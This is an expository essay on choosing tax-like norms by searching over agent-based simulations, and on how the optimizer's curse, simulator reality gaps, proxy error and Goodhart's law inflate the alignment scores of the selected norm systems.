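# Overoptimizing Norms Against Simulators and Proxy Measures of Alignment

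## How a simulated society gives a norm an alignment score

In research on multi-agent systems, a norm is a rule that a designer or authority imposes on a society, such as a tax rate, a fine for evading the tax, or a formula for sharing out a common fund. The word can also mean habits that develop without anyone imposing them, but this section doesn't cover those. Many imposed norms contain numbers that someone has to choose. A norm system is a set of norms with every number filled in. For example, the rule "each of five wealth groups pays its own rate" leaves the rates open. Once the authority sets those rates (10%, 15% and so on) and the fines, it has a norm system.

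A designer can choose the numbers in a tax code by first testing them in an agent-based model, a program that simulates many individuals, called agents, who act by set or learned rules and whose actions determine the state of the whole society. The designer feeds in a tax code, runs the simulation for a while and measures the outcome, such as how evenly the agents now hold their wealth. The designer can repeat this for ten thousand tax codes and keep the one with the best result. That tax code may really make a society more equal, but its result could also come from a flaw in the simulator, a wrong guess about how people respond to taxes, a poor measure of equality, or a lucky set of random runs. The designer can't tell which from the number alone.

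Researchers run such searches on different simulated societies. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a planning program sets taxes for four agents that build houses and trade resources on a 25-by-25 map. The agents keep learning while the planner works. The planner cannot observe each agent's skill, and it revises the tax every 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Its score is equality times productivity. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) uses evolutionary algorithms to search for norms that serve several values at once.

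The newest simulators use large language models as the agents, and *Artificial Institutions* (2026) lists "policy rehearsal" as one of their uses. In its main experiment, changing only the institutional rules, with the agents and their payoffs held fixed, changed outcomes about as much as switching between very different families of language model. Rules therefore affect outcomes in these societies enough to make searching over them worthwhile. The result is also a reason for caution, because many simulations treat such rules as background detail.

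### From a norm to a number

*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) is a good example because it sets out the whole procedure for a society small enough to understand fully.

At any moment, the society is in some state, which is a complete description of who owns what and who belongs to which group. The agents' joint action moves the society to a new state, and a chain of these transitions from the starting state is called a path. Norms change which transitions can happen. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), the formal framework on which the method builds, gives a simple example. Without taxes, a worker who has $x$ before payday has $x$ plus a salary afterward. A norm imposing a 20% income tax replaces that transition with one that leaves the worker with $x$ plus 80% of the salary.

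Next, the designer has to define what the value means in this society. "Equality" might mean an even spread of wealth in a tax system, or an even split of the chores in a household. Montes and Sierra require the designer to express this meaning as a function $f_v$ that takes a state of the society and returns a grade between −1 and 1. A grade of −1 means the state strongly opposes the value $v$, 0 means it is neutral, and 1 means it strongly promotes $v$. The method cannot start without this function, and they leave defining it entirely to the designer.

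The alignment of a norm system $N$ with the value $v$ is then the expected grade of the state in which the society ends up:

$$\mathrm{Algn}(N,v)=\mathbb{E}\left[f_v(\text{final state of a path under } N)\right]$$

The formula includes an expectation because chance affects every run, for instance in who starts out rich and which tax evaders the authorities catch. Nobody can calculate it by hand for a society of any complexity, so the simulator runs many random paths under the same norm system, grades the last state of each, and takes the average grade as the alignment score.

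Sierra and colleagues had earlier scored each transition by how much better or worse the new state was than the old one, then averaged the scores. In the first version of their method, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) graded only the final state. They reasoned that a policy-maker has a long-term target and cares where the society ends up. A norm system that ruins people for nine steps and restores them at the tenth and last therefore scores as well as one that never harmed them. The 2022 paper mentions the option of grading every state on the path and taking the average or the minimum, but does not use it.

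The 2021 paper also states that the grading functions "serve as proxies of the values they represent". A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about.

### The tax society

The society in both papers has 200 agents, each with a starting wealth drawn at random, uniformly, between 0 and 100. At every step the simulator ranks them by wealth and cuts the ranking into five groups of 40, from the poorest to the richest. Everyone is supposed to pay into a common fund. The fund earns a fixed 5% and then goes back to the agents in full. Ten of the 200 are evaders, who try to skip the payment every time but still collect their share of the fund. Four norms govern all this:

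- The tax rates: for each of the five groups, the fraction of current wealth that a member must pay at each step, anywhere from 0 to 1.
- The redistribution shares: for each group, the fraction of the fund that goes to it, which its members split equally. The five shares must add up to 1.
- The catch rate: the probability that the authorities detect an evader at a given step. Montes and Sierra cap it at one half, to mimic the difficulty of tax enforcement.
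- The fine: a further fraction that a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax, also between 0 and 1. An agent never pays more than it owns.

That makes twelve numbers, but only eleven are independent because the shares must sum to 1. Each combination of values for the twelve is one norm system.

The agents make no decisions, so the ten evaders always try to evade and the other 190 always pay, whatever the rates, the fine or the chance of getting caught. Montes and Sierra chose this simplification to keep the focus on the search, and they call the number of evaders arbitrary. They expect that if agents reasoned about whether to comply, the best norm system would depend on how they reasoned. They also say the example is not meant as a reliable picture of tax policy. Still, they end the 2021 paper by suggesting the approach for automated policy analysis and design, and in the 2022 paper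 they name real policy problems as a next step, so it is fair to ask how useful a score from such a simulator would be.

For equality the grade is

$$f_{\text{eq}} = 1 - 2\,GI$$

where $GI$ is the Gini index, the standard statistic for inequality of wealth or income. To compute it, take the average gap in wealth over all pairs of agents and divide by twice the average wealth. It is 0 when everyone owns the same and close to 1 when one agent owns nearly everything, so the grade runs from 1 down to about −1.

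Fairness gets a narrower meaning: evaders should end up poor. The grade is

$$f_{\text{fair}} = 2p - 1$$

where $p$ is the share of the ten evaders who finish in the poorest fifth of the population. If all ten finish there, the grade is 1. If none does, it is −1.

When the taxes, catch rate and fine are all zero, the society stays in its starting state. A uniform distribution of wealth has a Gini index of one third, which gives an equality grade of about 0.33. An evader has a one-in-five chance of starting in the poorest fifth, which gives a fairness grade of about −0.6. Montes and Sierra report 0.34 and −0.59 for this do-nothing norm system. These figures are the baseline for the grades a search finds, so about a third of an equality grade above 0.9 was there before anyone paid tax.

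They also define a combined grade for the two values, which is the product of the separate grades. The sign is flipped when both are negative, so that a society that fails on both does not get a positive grade.

### The search

The designer wants the norm system with the highest alignment. With eleven free numbers and no formula for how the score depends on them, trying every combination isn't feasible, so Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding. It starts with 100 norm systems with random numbers and scores each one in the simulator. To choose each parent, it draws two norm systems at random and keeps the higher-scoring one. It then blends the two parents' numbers to produce offspring. When there are enough offspring, they replace the old population, except that the 5 best norm systems from the old generation (the "elites") take the places of the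 worst offspring. The process then repeats with the new population.

Each score is an average over 500 simulated paths of 10 steps each. The search stops when a norm system scores above 0.9, after 50 rounds without a new best candidate, or after 500 rounds in total. A search that ran all 500 rounds would score about 50,000 norm systems on 25 million simulated paths, for a toy society with twelve adjustable numbers. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely a search looks for high-scoring norm systems.

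The published searches reached 0.95 for equality and 0.93 for fairness, both past the 0.9 threshold. The search for the combined grade reached 0.66, so one of the other two stopping rules must have ended it. Some of the odd features of the tax codes behind these scores depend on the evaders never changing their behaviour.

Norms can also be connected to values without simulation. Serramià and colleagues, whose work Montes and Sierra regard as the closest to their own, start from a list of candidate norms and a function giving how strongly each norm supports each value. An optimizer then picks the set of norms with the most support that also meets some consistency requirements, such as leaving out norms that contradict each other. The support figures are an input, so a designer who believes that a wealth tax promotes equality writes down a number for it, and no simulation tests that belief.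 Montes and Sierra object that the support a norm gives to a value should be determined empirically, from the outcomes the norm brings about. That seems right, but their own outcomes come from a program that the designer wrote. When the designer supplies the support figures directly, any error must come from those figures, and a critic can read them one by one. In a simulator, the designer's assumptions about people and money affect the score through thousands of interactions, which makes it much harder to see which assumption a high score rests on.

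### Three gaps between the score and the true value

Suppose a search hands the designer a norm system $N$ with a high score. Four quantities matter, and it is easy to run them together:

- $\hat A(N)$, the estimated score, which is the average over the runs that the simulator actually made.
- $A_{\text{sim}}(N)$, the expected score in the simulator, which the average would approach if the runs went on forever.
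- $A_{\text{real}}(N)$, the expected score if an authority enacted $N$ in the real society and somebody computed the same grade from the real outcome.
- $U(N)$, the true value: how well $N$ would serve the intended value among real people, on the same scale from −1 to 1.

The designer sees only $\hat A$ and wants $U$. The distance between them splits exactly into three parts:

$$\hat A - U = \underbrace{(\hat A - A_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{sim}} - A_{\text{real}})}_{\text{reality gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{real}} - U)}_{\text{proxy error}}$$

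The three parts add up exactly to the overstatement because the intermediate quantities cancel. In an invented example, a norm system might have an estimated score of 0.95, an expected score of 0.94 in the simulator, an expected score of 0.60 in the real society, and a true value of 0.40. The overstatement of 0.55 then consists of 0.01 of sampling noise, 0.34 of reality gap and 0.20 of proxy error. Any of the three parts can also be negative, which means that part understates how good the norm system is.

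Sampling noise is the part of the error that the designer can reduce by paying for more runs. It exists because the designer averages a finite number of runs, in this case 500.

The term "reality gap" comes from robotics, where engineers train a controller on simulated physics and then load it into a real machine. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) explains that the learning algorithm tends to exploit any physical impossibility the simulator allows if doing so raises its score, and the finished controller can then damage the robot. *Examining the simulation-to-reality gap of a wheel loader digging in deformable terrain* (2023) sorts the causes into model errors (missing or oversimplified physics, wrong parameters), numerical errors and implementation errors. It also offers a sensible standard, that the gap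 is small enough when it is less than the natural variation between one real machine and another.

Simulated societies can have all of those faults, plus one that simulations of soil and steel do not have, because people respond to the rule itself. The reality gap can therefore contain two kinds of fault. One is a simulator artifact, a feature of the program with no counterpart in the real society. In the tax society, for example, money grows by 5% when it passes through the common fund but does not grow in private hands. If a designer graded that society by total wealth, the search would select a 100% tax on everybody, because only taxed money grows.

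Behavioural misspecification is a wrong model of how people react to a norm. If the same 100% tax is collected and the fund is shared out evenly, the 190 law-abiding agents all own exactly the same amount after a single step, which improves the equality score. The program gives the agents no way to work less, hide anything or move away, but in a real population those reactions would decide the result.

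Proxy error would remain even with a perfect simulator. The Gini index measures only relative wealth, so a society in which everyone is equally destitute gets the top grade for equality. The fairness grade counts the evaders in the poorest fifth but ignores how rich the others are, so an evader just above the line counts the same as one who is the richest agent in the society. In Montes and Sierra's own results, some evaders finished much richer than the average law-abiding agent under the norms that scored best for equality. Their 2021 paper remarks that this goes against their sense of what a fair tax code should produce, although the fairness grade does not explicitly capture it.

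$U$ is difficult to specify because people disagree about what equality or fairness requires. The framework of Sierra and colleagues allows for this by tying every preference to a particular agent, so one norm can align with a value for one person and not for another. Montes and Sierra replace the individual agents with a single outside examiner, such as a tax authority. If a person finds an outcome unfair even though the examiner's function grades it highly, they are using a different standard. $U$ stands for that standard, whoever holds it, and it may be hard to quantify. Someone could define "equality" in the model as the examiner's function, making proxy error zero by definition, but the person would still be judging the outcome by a different standard.

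### Why a search finds the favourable errors

If the designer scored one tax code picked in advance, the three errors might push its score up or down, with no particular reason to expect either. Searching for the highest score favors codes whose errors push it up. Suppose tax code A has a true value of 0.6 and a score of 0.6, while tax code B has a true value of 0.5 and a score of 0.7. The search returns B because B's score is 0.2 too high. Among thousands of candidates, many will have about the same true value, so the top scorer will differ from them mostly in how far its score overstates its true value.

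A little algebra makes the point general. Write $e(N)$ for the whole error, $\hat A(N) - U(N)$. Let $W$ be the norm system that wins the search and $B$ the one that is truly best. $W$ won, so its score is at least as high as the score of $B$:

$$U(W) + e(W) \ge U(B) + e(B)$$

Rearranging gives

$$e(W) - e(B) \ge U(B) - U(W) \ge 0$$

In words, the winner's score is at least as inflated as the score of the truly best norm system, and the true value that the designer loses by enacting the winner can never be larger than the difference between the two errors. (The argument needs only that the search found something scoring at least as high as $B$. It does not need the search to be perfect.)

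A simulator that overstates every norm system by the same 0.3 does no harm to the choice, because the ranking comes out right and $W$ is as good as $B$. So showing that a simulator is biased does not show that its recommendations are bad. The harm comes from errors that differ between norm systems, and good average accuracy is weak protection against these. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue that learned simulators in general can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a strong optimizer will learn to visit repeatedly. They would therefore judge a simulator by the largest gap between simulated and real performance that any policy can produce, not by its typical error.

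The genetic algorithm breeds new norm systems from high scorers, so the offspring tend to inherit whatever made their parents score high, provided that it depends on the numbers in the norm system. This includes real improvements, but also gains from exploiting an artifact, a wrong model of behaviour or a weakness in the grading function, and all of these can build up over generations. Luck in the random runs is not inherited, because the offspring get fresh runs of their own. Raising the number of runs from 500 to 50,000 would therefore deal with sampling noise but leave the search just as free to exploit the other flaws.

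Goodhart's law is the warning that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The inequality above doesn't imply a claim that strong. It allows the winner to be far better than the current tax code and only slightly worse than the best one available, and a designer might be very happy with that. It also allows overoptimization, in which further searching keeps raising the score while the true value falls. Which of the two happens depends on how much the errors vary across the norm systems the search can reach, compared with how much the true value varies.

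## Sampling noise: why the winning score is too high

Even with a perfect simulator and grading function, the winning norm system's score would be too high on average, because the search picks the highest of many noisy scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

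Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The analyst's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions. But the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 0.85. This bias comes entirely from choosing by the estimates, and it grows with the number of options. The average is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

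Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes only a few lines. For a fixed list of candidate norm systems, let $W$ be the one with the highest estimated score and $B$ the one with the highest expected score in the simulator. Then

$$\hat A(W)-A_{\text{sim}}(W)\;\ge\;\hat A(B)-A_{\text{sim}}(W)\;\ge\;\hat A(B)-A_{\text{sim}}(B)$$

The first step holds because $W$ won, and the second because $B$ is the best. Over many repetitions of the random runs, the right-hand side averages zero, because $B$ is the same norm system every time and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side is the winner's overestimate. It is always at least as large as the right-hand side, so its average can't be negative, and that average is above zero whenever noise can make a worse candidate win.

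A designer who knows roughly how the expected scores are spread out can correct for this. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and each estimate adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$. The expected true score of a candidate, given its estimate, is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A_{\text{sim}}\mid \hat A\right]=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\hat A-m)$$

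The "true score" here is the expected score in the simulator, not the true value to real people. The formula pulls every estimate toward the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose a population has a mean of 0.90 and a true spread of 0.02, and one candidate scores 0.95. If $s$ is 0.009, the corrected score is about 0.94. If $s$ is 0.063, it is about 0.905, because most of that candidate's lead was probably luck.

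Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by corrected values of this kind. When every candidate gets the same number of runs, the correction lowers the reported score without changing the ranking. However, $m$ and $\tau$ are hard to know. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the correction removes the bias only if the assumed spread matches the real one. A designer who assumes too wide a spread will correct too little.

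### The size of the error in the tax model

Suppose the grade of a single run in the tax model has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of 500 runs then has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.009. If all the 50,000 or so norm systems in a full-length search had the same expected score and independent noise, the winner would just be the one with the luckiest runs. The highest of 50,000 normal draws is on average about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score would be too high by about 0.04. With 10 runs per candidate, the standard error would be 0.063 and the overestimate about 0.27.

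The number of candidates matters much less. With 5,000 equal candidates the figure of 4.2 only drops to 3.7.

For a given number of candidates and runs, 0.04 is a worst case. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, and it is certain to equal that error only when all the candidates are equally good. In a real search, many early norm systems are so much worse than later ones that they are very unlikely to get the top score by luck. The search may also stop long before it has scored 50,000 candidates. The searches for equality and fairness, for example, could stop once a score passed 0.9.

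The errors may not be independent either. If the simulator gave every candidate the same random starting wealth, a lucky draw would raise many scores together and have less effect on which one wins. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. With independent errors, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the selected option looks too good on average. If the errors always move together, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears.

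The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, because Montes and Sierra do not report how much the grades vary from run to run. For the do-nothing norm system, we can calculate the actual value. The fairness grade there depends only on how many of the ten evaders happen to start in the poorest fifth, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.25. The equality grade depends on the Gini index of 200 random draws, and its standard deviation is about 0.03. So at that baseline, 0.2 is about right for fairness but far too high for equality.

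Sampling noise explains very little of the improvement these searches found. Even subtracting the full 0.04 from the published scores would only lower equality from 0.95 to 0.91 and fairness from 0.93 to 0.89, whereas doing nothing scores 0.34 and −0.59 respectively.

### Elites can keep their luck

Offspring don't inherit their parents' luck, but the five elites that the genetic algorithm copies into each new generation keep any luck in their scores if the algorithm doesn't score them again. Montes and Sierra don't say whether it does. They write that copying the elites guarantees that the alignment of the most promising norm system will not decrease from one generation to the next.

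If the elites keep their scores, the guarantee holds for the best stored score, since only a higher score can replace it, but not for the expected score. Suppose the best elite has an expected score of 0.640 and a slightly lucky stored score of 0.650. A new norm system with an expected score of 0.635 gets luckier runs, scores 0.655, and takes first place. The best stored score has risen by 0.005, but the expected score of the top norm system has fallen by 0.005.

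An elite with a lucky score also wins more of the contests that decide which norm systems breed. It can end the search too early, because the algorithm stops after 50 rounds without a new best candidate, and a slightly better norm system may not beat the lucky score. This matters most for the search on the combined grade, which never reached the 0.9 threshold.

If the algorithm scores the elites again in every round, one that scored well by luck soon loses its advantage. But then the best score can fall between rounds, so the guarantee no longer holds even for the estimated score. The winning score in the final round would still be too high, by about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.02, among 100 equally good candidates.

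### An inflated score and a wrong choice

The winning score can be too high even when no other norm system is better. If all 50,000 norm systems were equally good, the winner's score would be 0.04 too high, but the designer would lose nothing by enacting that system.

The average of the middle term in the proof is the expected score that the designer loses by taking $W$ instead of $B$, and it can't be larger than the average overestimate. So if noise is the only error and the list of candidates is fixed, a winning score that is too high by 0.04 on average means the designer loses at most 0.04 on average.

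In the three-option example, when the true values are spaced a fixed gap apart, the winning score can be much too high even if a wrong choice loses little value. With a gap of 0.2, the analyst picks the best option only 42% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.84 on average, but even the worst choice loses only 0.4. With a gap of 2, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. An error in their original simulation had made the overestimate shrink much too quickly as the gap grew, to 0.05 at a gap of 2, and Ben-Haim still reproduces the old numbers.

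An inflated score can still mislead a designer who compares the winner with the current tax code. Nobody selected the current code for its high score, so its estimate doesn't have this bias. A reform that is expensive to introduce could look worthwhile when it isn't.

### Correcting the estimate for a selected policy

A designer with a simulator can get an unbiased score for the winner by running it again with fresh random numbers. Repeating a field trial is harder. For cases like a government choosing the best of several programs from a trial, *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) shows how to correct the winner's estimate using the original data.

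They start from the fact that the winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's. When the estimates are independent, they treat the winner's as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. Their corrected estimate is the true value that would make the observed estimate the median of that distribution. Their main result is that this corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever option wins and whatever the true values are. The same approach gives confidence intervals that contain the true value at least as often as they should.

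The size of the correction depends on how close the runner-up's score is to the winner's. If the winning score is 0.950 with a standard error of 0.009, the correction is negligible when the runner-up scored 0.920. The corrected score is about 0.942 when the runner-up scored 0.945, but falls to about 0.895 when the runner-up scored 0.949. The method becomes erratic in near-ties like this last one, and its confidence intervals can become infinitely long, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026).

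Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first computes a range for the winner wide enough to allow for any option having won, then applies the correction within that range. Both versions assume that the set of options is given and that the estimates are approximately normal. A genetic search doesn't fit these assumptions neatly, because the scores in one round determine which candidates exist in the next.

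One of their examples concerns where families with housing vouchers should move. They selected neighborhoods in the 50 largest US commuting zones by estimated economic mobility, meaning how well children from poorer families do as adults. The uncorrected estimates put children in the selected neighborhoods 12.25 percentile points higher in the income distribution as adults than children in the average neighborhood where voucher families lived. The hybrid method lowered this to 10.27, so the selected neighborhoods still looked much better, but the average confidence interval became about three times as wide. Shrinkage with a normal distribution worked less well in simulations based on these data. Its intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the zone.

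The corrected estimate can be much less certain than that. In *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (2021), which reports a large immunization experiment, the hybrid method lowered the estimated effect of the best policy from 4.02 to 3.26, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 6.25.

The other main example in *Inference on Winners* is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. At the San Jose site, the program raised earnings by more than 6,500 dollars per person over two years, while the other sites showed little effect. The US Department of Labor then tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of 1,135 dollars.

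Andrews and colleagues conclude that the program's effect really was different at the new sites, perhaps because those sites lacked San Jose's close connections with local employers. The optimizer's curse seems to explain very little of the difference. In simulations based on the trial, the winning site's estimate was typically too high by nearly 2,000 dollars, but San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that correcting its actual estimate changed it by at most 3 dollars. The researchers had to reconstruct the trial's standard errors from incomplete records, but those errors would have to be at least 1.72 times larger to overturn their conclusion.

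### Why more runs cure only this error

A bigger trial in San Jose would have measured the effect there more precisely, but it wouldn't have predicted the failure elsewhere. Extra simulation runs have the same limitation. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs makes it ten times smaller, but the reality gap and proxy error of a given norm system stay the same. The winning system could even have larger errors of these two kinds, since a less noisy search can pick up small gains from simulator artifacts that it would have missed at 500 runs.

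*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large an error can remain when researchers evaluate algorithms that assign refugees to cities. Researchers fit a model that predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each city, choose the assignment with the best predictions, and use a model to estimate how much employment would improve. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of this problem in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still gave estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published work.

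A common defense is to fit one model for choosing the assignment and another, on separate data, for evaluating it. This deals with noise, because the second model's random errors are unrelated to the choice, but not with errors that both models share. If both leave out the same feature of the job market, both can overrate the same assignments, and unlimited data of the same kind won't fix that. Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 recent papers on data-driven decisions in one leading journal had relied on a model to evaluate their recommendations. However, a large false gain in an artificial test doesn't prove that the real gains are false. After seeing the critique, the researchers behind one of the refugee algorithms re-estimated its benefits without a predictive model and still found an improvement.

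## Imperfect measures and wrong behavioural models: the theory

Running more simulations doesn't reduce the reality gap or the proxy error, but these errors don't have to lead to a bad choice. If every score in the search space is close to the true value, the norm system with the highest score is nearly as good as the best one available.

To prove this, suppose the error $e(N)$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for every norm system the search can reach. By the earlier algebra, the true value that the designer loses by enacting the winner $W$ instead of the truly best norm system $B$ is at most the difference between their errors, so

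$$U(B)-U(W)\;\le\;e(W)-e(B)\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

If no score is off by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, the highest-scoring norm is at most 0.1 worse than the best norm considered, no matter how long the search ran.

The same reasoning bounds the loss from overoptimization. If more searching replaces one winner with a higher-scoring one, the true value can fall by at most $2\varepsilon$, so a large loss requires a large error somewhere the search can reach.

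The bound is useful only if errors are small across the whole search space. A designer can check a simulator against data only for norms that some society has tried, and most norms in the space are untried. Widening the search can raise $\varepsilon$ but never lower it. Scores and true values both run from −1 to 1, so once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1 the bound guarantees nothing, because it allows a loss as large as the full width of the scale.

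### Four ways a measure stops working

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this. The norm-design examples below are invented.

- Regressional: a high score usually reflects both real merit and a favorable error, so selecting for the score selects for both. An authority that compares many formulas for sharing out a fund by one year's Gini index will tend to pick a good formula that also had a lucky year.
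- Extremal: selection pushes the society outside the range where anyone observed the link between score and value. If fines have always been between 10 and 100 dollars, higher fines may go with less evasion. A search might then choose a fine of 50,000 dollars, which evaders can't pay and courts refuse to impose.
- Causal: the authority's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Towns where people file their tax returns on time may have little evasion because residents trust the authority. A heavy fine for late filing brings the returns in on time but creates no trust, so evasion continues.
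- Adversarial: people with goals of their own respond to the measure. If an authority shares out a fund according to declared wealth, rich households can register property in their relatives' names. Measured inequality then falls while real inequality rises.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that these often occur together. They also split the extremal kind in two. In the first, the designer's equation is a simplification that was accurate only in the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. In the second, the equation was right for that range, but the relation changes beyond it, as with the courts that stop imposing the fine.

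Regressional failures are unavoidable with any inexact measure, but they are also the mildest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats them as the easiest to beat and advises "just use Bayes". The shrinkage formula for sampling noise is one way to do that. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp and typical cases give no sign of it. Adversarial failures require people or programs capable of gaming the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the standard source of measured overoptimization curves, leaves them out because its AI models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately. Similarly, if simulated agents can't hide property, the simulation will never show a designer that real people would hide it.

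### When harder selection hurts

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional kind, the score is the true value plus normally distributed noise. The winner's score is too high, but selecting harder still yields better norm systems. Harder selection can stop helping when the error has a different distribution, depending on the distribution's tail, which describes how quickly the probability of an error falls as errors get larger. A normal distribution has a light tail, so an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. Under a power law, which has a heavy tail, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed factor, and enormous errors remain possible.

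El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how a measure's error affects selection. They imagine drawing candidates at random, keeping those that score above a threshold $m$, and raising the threshold. Their main results assume that the error is independent of the true value, so that good and bad candidates are equally likely to be overrated by any given amount.

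Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A candidate with true value $u$ passes a threshold $m$ only if its error is at least $m-u$. If errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, the relative chances of good and bad candidates passing don't depend on $m$ once $m$ is above 1. The average true value of those that pass stays at about 0.90, so raising the threshold further wastes effort but does no damage.

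Now suppose the errors follow a power law. The smallest is 0.01, and the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-2.5}$. With a threshold of 1, the candidates that pass have an average true value of about 0.99. The average drops to 0.64 with a threshold of 2 and 0.52 with a threshold of 11, and it keeps falling toward 0.50, the average of a random pick. At a very high threshold, a candidate needs an enormous error to pass, and having a true value of 1 instead of 0 hardly reduces the error it needs. A designer would have to draw about 230,000 random candidates to find one that scores above 2, so this decline takes a lot of searching to reach. A genetic algorithm doesn't draw at random and may reach it sooner.

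A high overall correlation between score and true value gives little protection when errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough rule that, with a correlation of 0.99, choosing from a group narrower than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. With normal errors and the same correlation, their formula implies that the score stays informative up to about the top one in 50 billion.

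Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give definitions for the possible outcomes as the threshold approaches the top of the score's range:

| Case | Correlation of score and true value among top scorers | Average true value of top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
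| Benign | Goes to zero | Goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Goes to its minimum |

The power-law example above is weak by these definitions, since the average settles at 0.50 and the minimum is 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called the same case strong because they used that word whenever the correlation among top scorers turns negative. In later work, "strong Goodhart" can have either meaning.

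Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption of independence. Let the true value and the error be jointly normal with mean zero, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For a high threshold $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U\mid \hat A>m\right]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

If $a=1$, $b=0.25$ and $c=0$, the average true value is about 80% of the threshold and keeps rising with it. The result requires the true value to vary more than the error ($a>b$), which guarantees that this fraction is positive. Without that condition, even normal errors can do harm. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the average true value by a quarter of a point. Light tails therefore don't guarantee that optimization is safe when a simulator's errors are larger than the real differences between norm systems and tend to inflate the scores of bad ones.

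Their example of the strong case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the true value is lower. As the threshold rises, the average true value approaches zero, the lowest value possible in the example, because large errors tend to go with bad candidates. Surprisingly, it approaches zero faster when the error's tail is lighter. A heavier tail weakens the link between large errors and bad candidates because even fairly good candidates then get large errors.

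Whether real errors have heavy tails has to be measured. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined reward models, which are programs that grade a language model's answers in place of human judges, and found that the errors looked light-tailed. They warn that future sources of reward could still have heavy-tailed errors, since such distributions are common in real-world applications. We can infer little from their result about simulated societies, whose errors come from different sources.

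### Scores that can't exceed 1

The tail results do not carry over directly to the equality and fairness grades, which lie between −1 and 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have theorems for a bounded true value, but the score in them has no upper limit. When the score and the true value both lie between −1 and 1, no error can be larger than 2, so there is no heavy tail in the mathematical sense and no infinite loss.

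The ceiling of 1 on the measured score also means that the error cannot be independent of the true value over the full range. A norm system with a true value of 0.9 can be overrated by at most 0.1, while one with a true value of −0.5 can be overrated by up to 1.5. Only bad norm systems can therefore have the largest overstatements. This resembles the harmful link in Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, although such large errors are not necessarily common.

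When the score is bounded, the outcome of hard selection depends on which norm systems score near the maximum, and theorems about tails can't determine which ones those are. Suppose 40 tax codes have an equality score above 0.99. Ten of them make everyone equally comfortable and have a true value of 0.9, while thirty make everyone equally destitute and have a true value of −0.8. A designer who picks one of the 40 at random gets a true value of −0.375 on average. If the proportions were reversed, the average would be 0.475.

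The tail results are more relevant to searches that use scores without a ceiling, such as total wealth, or the product of equality and productivity in the house-building simulation described earlier.

### Objectives that leave something out

A designer may measure equality perfectly and still leave out other things people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when such an omission is disastrous. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and people always prefer more of each. The optimizer's objective increases with some of these attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. Limited resources keep the attributes from all rising forever, and each attribute has a minimum value.

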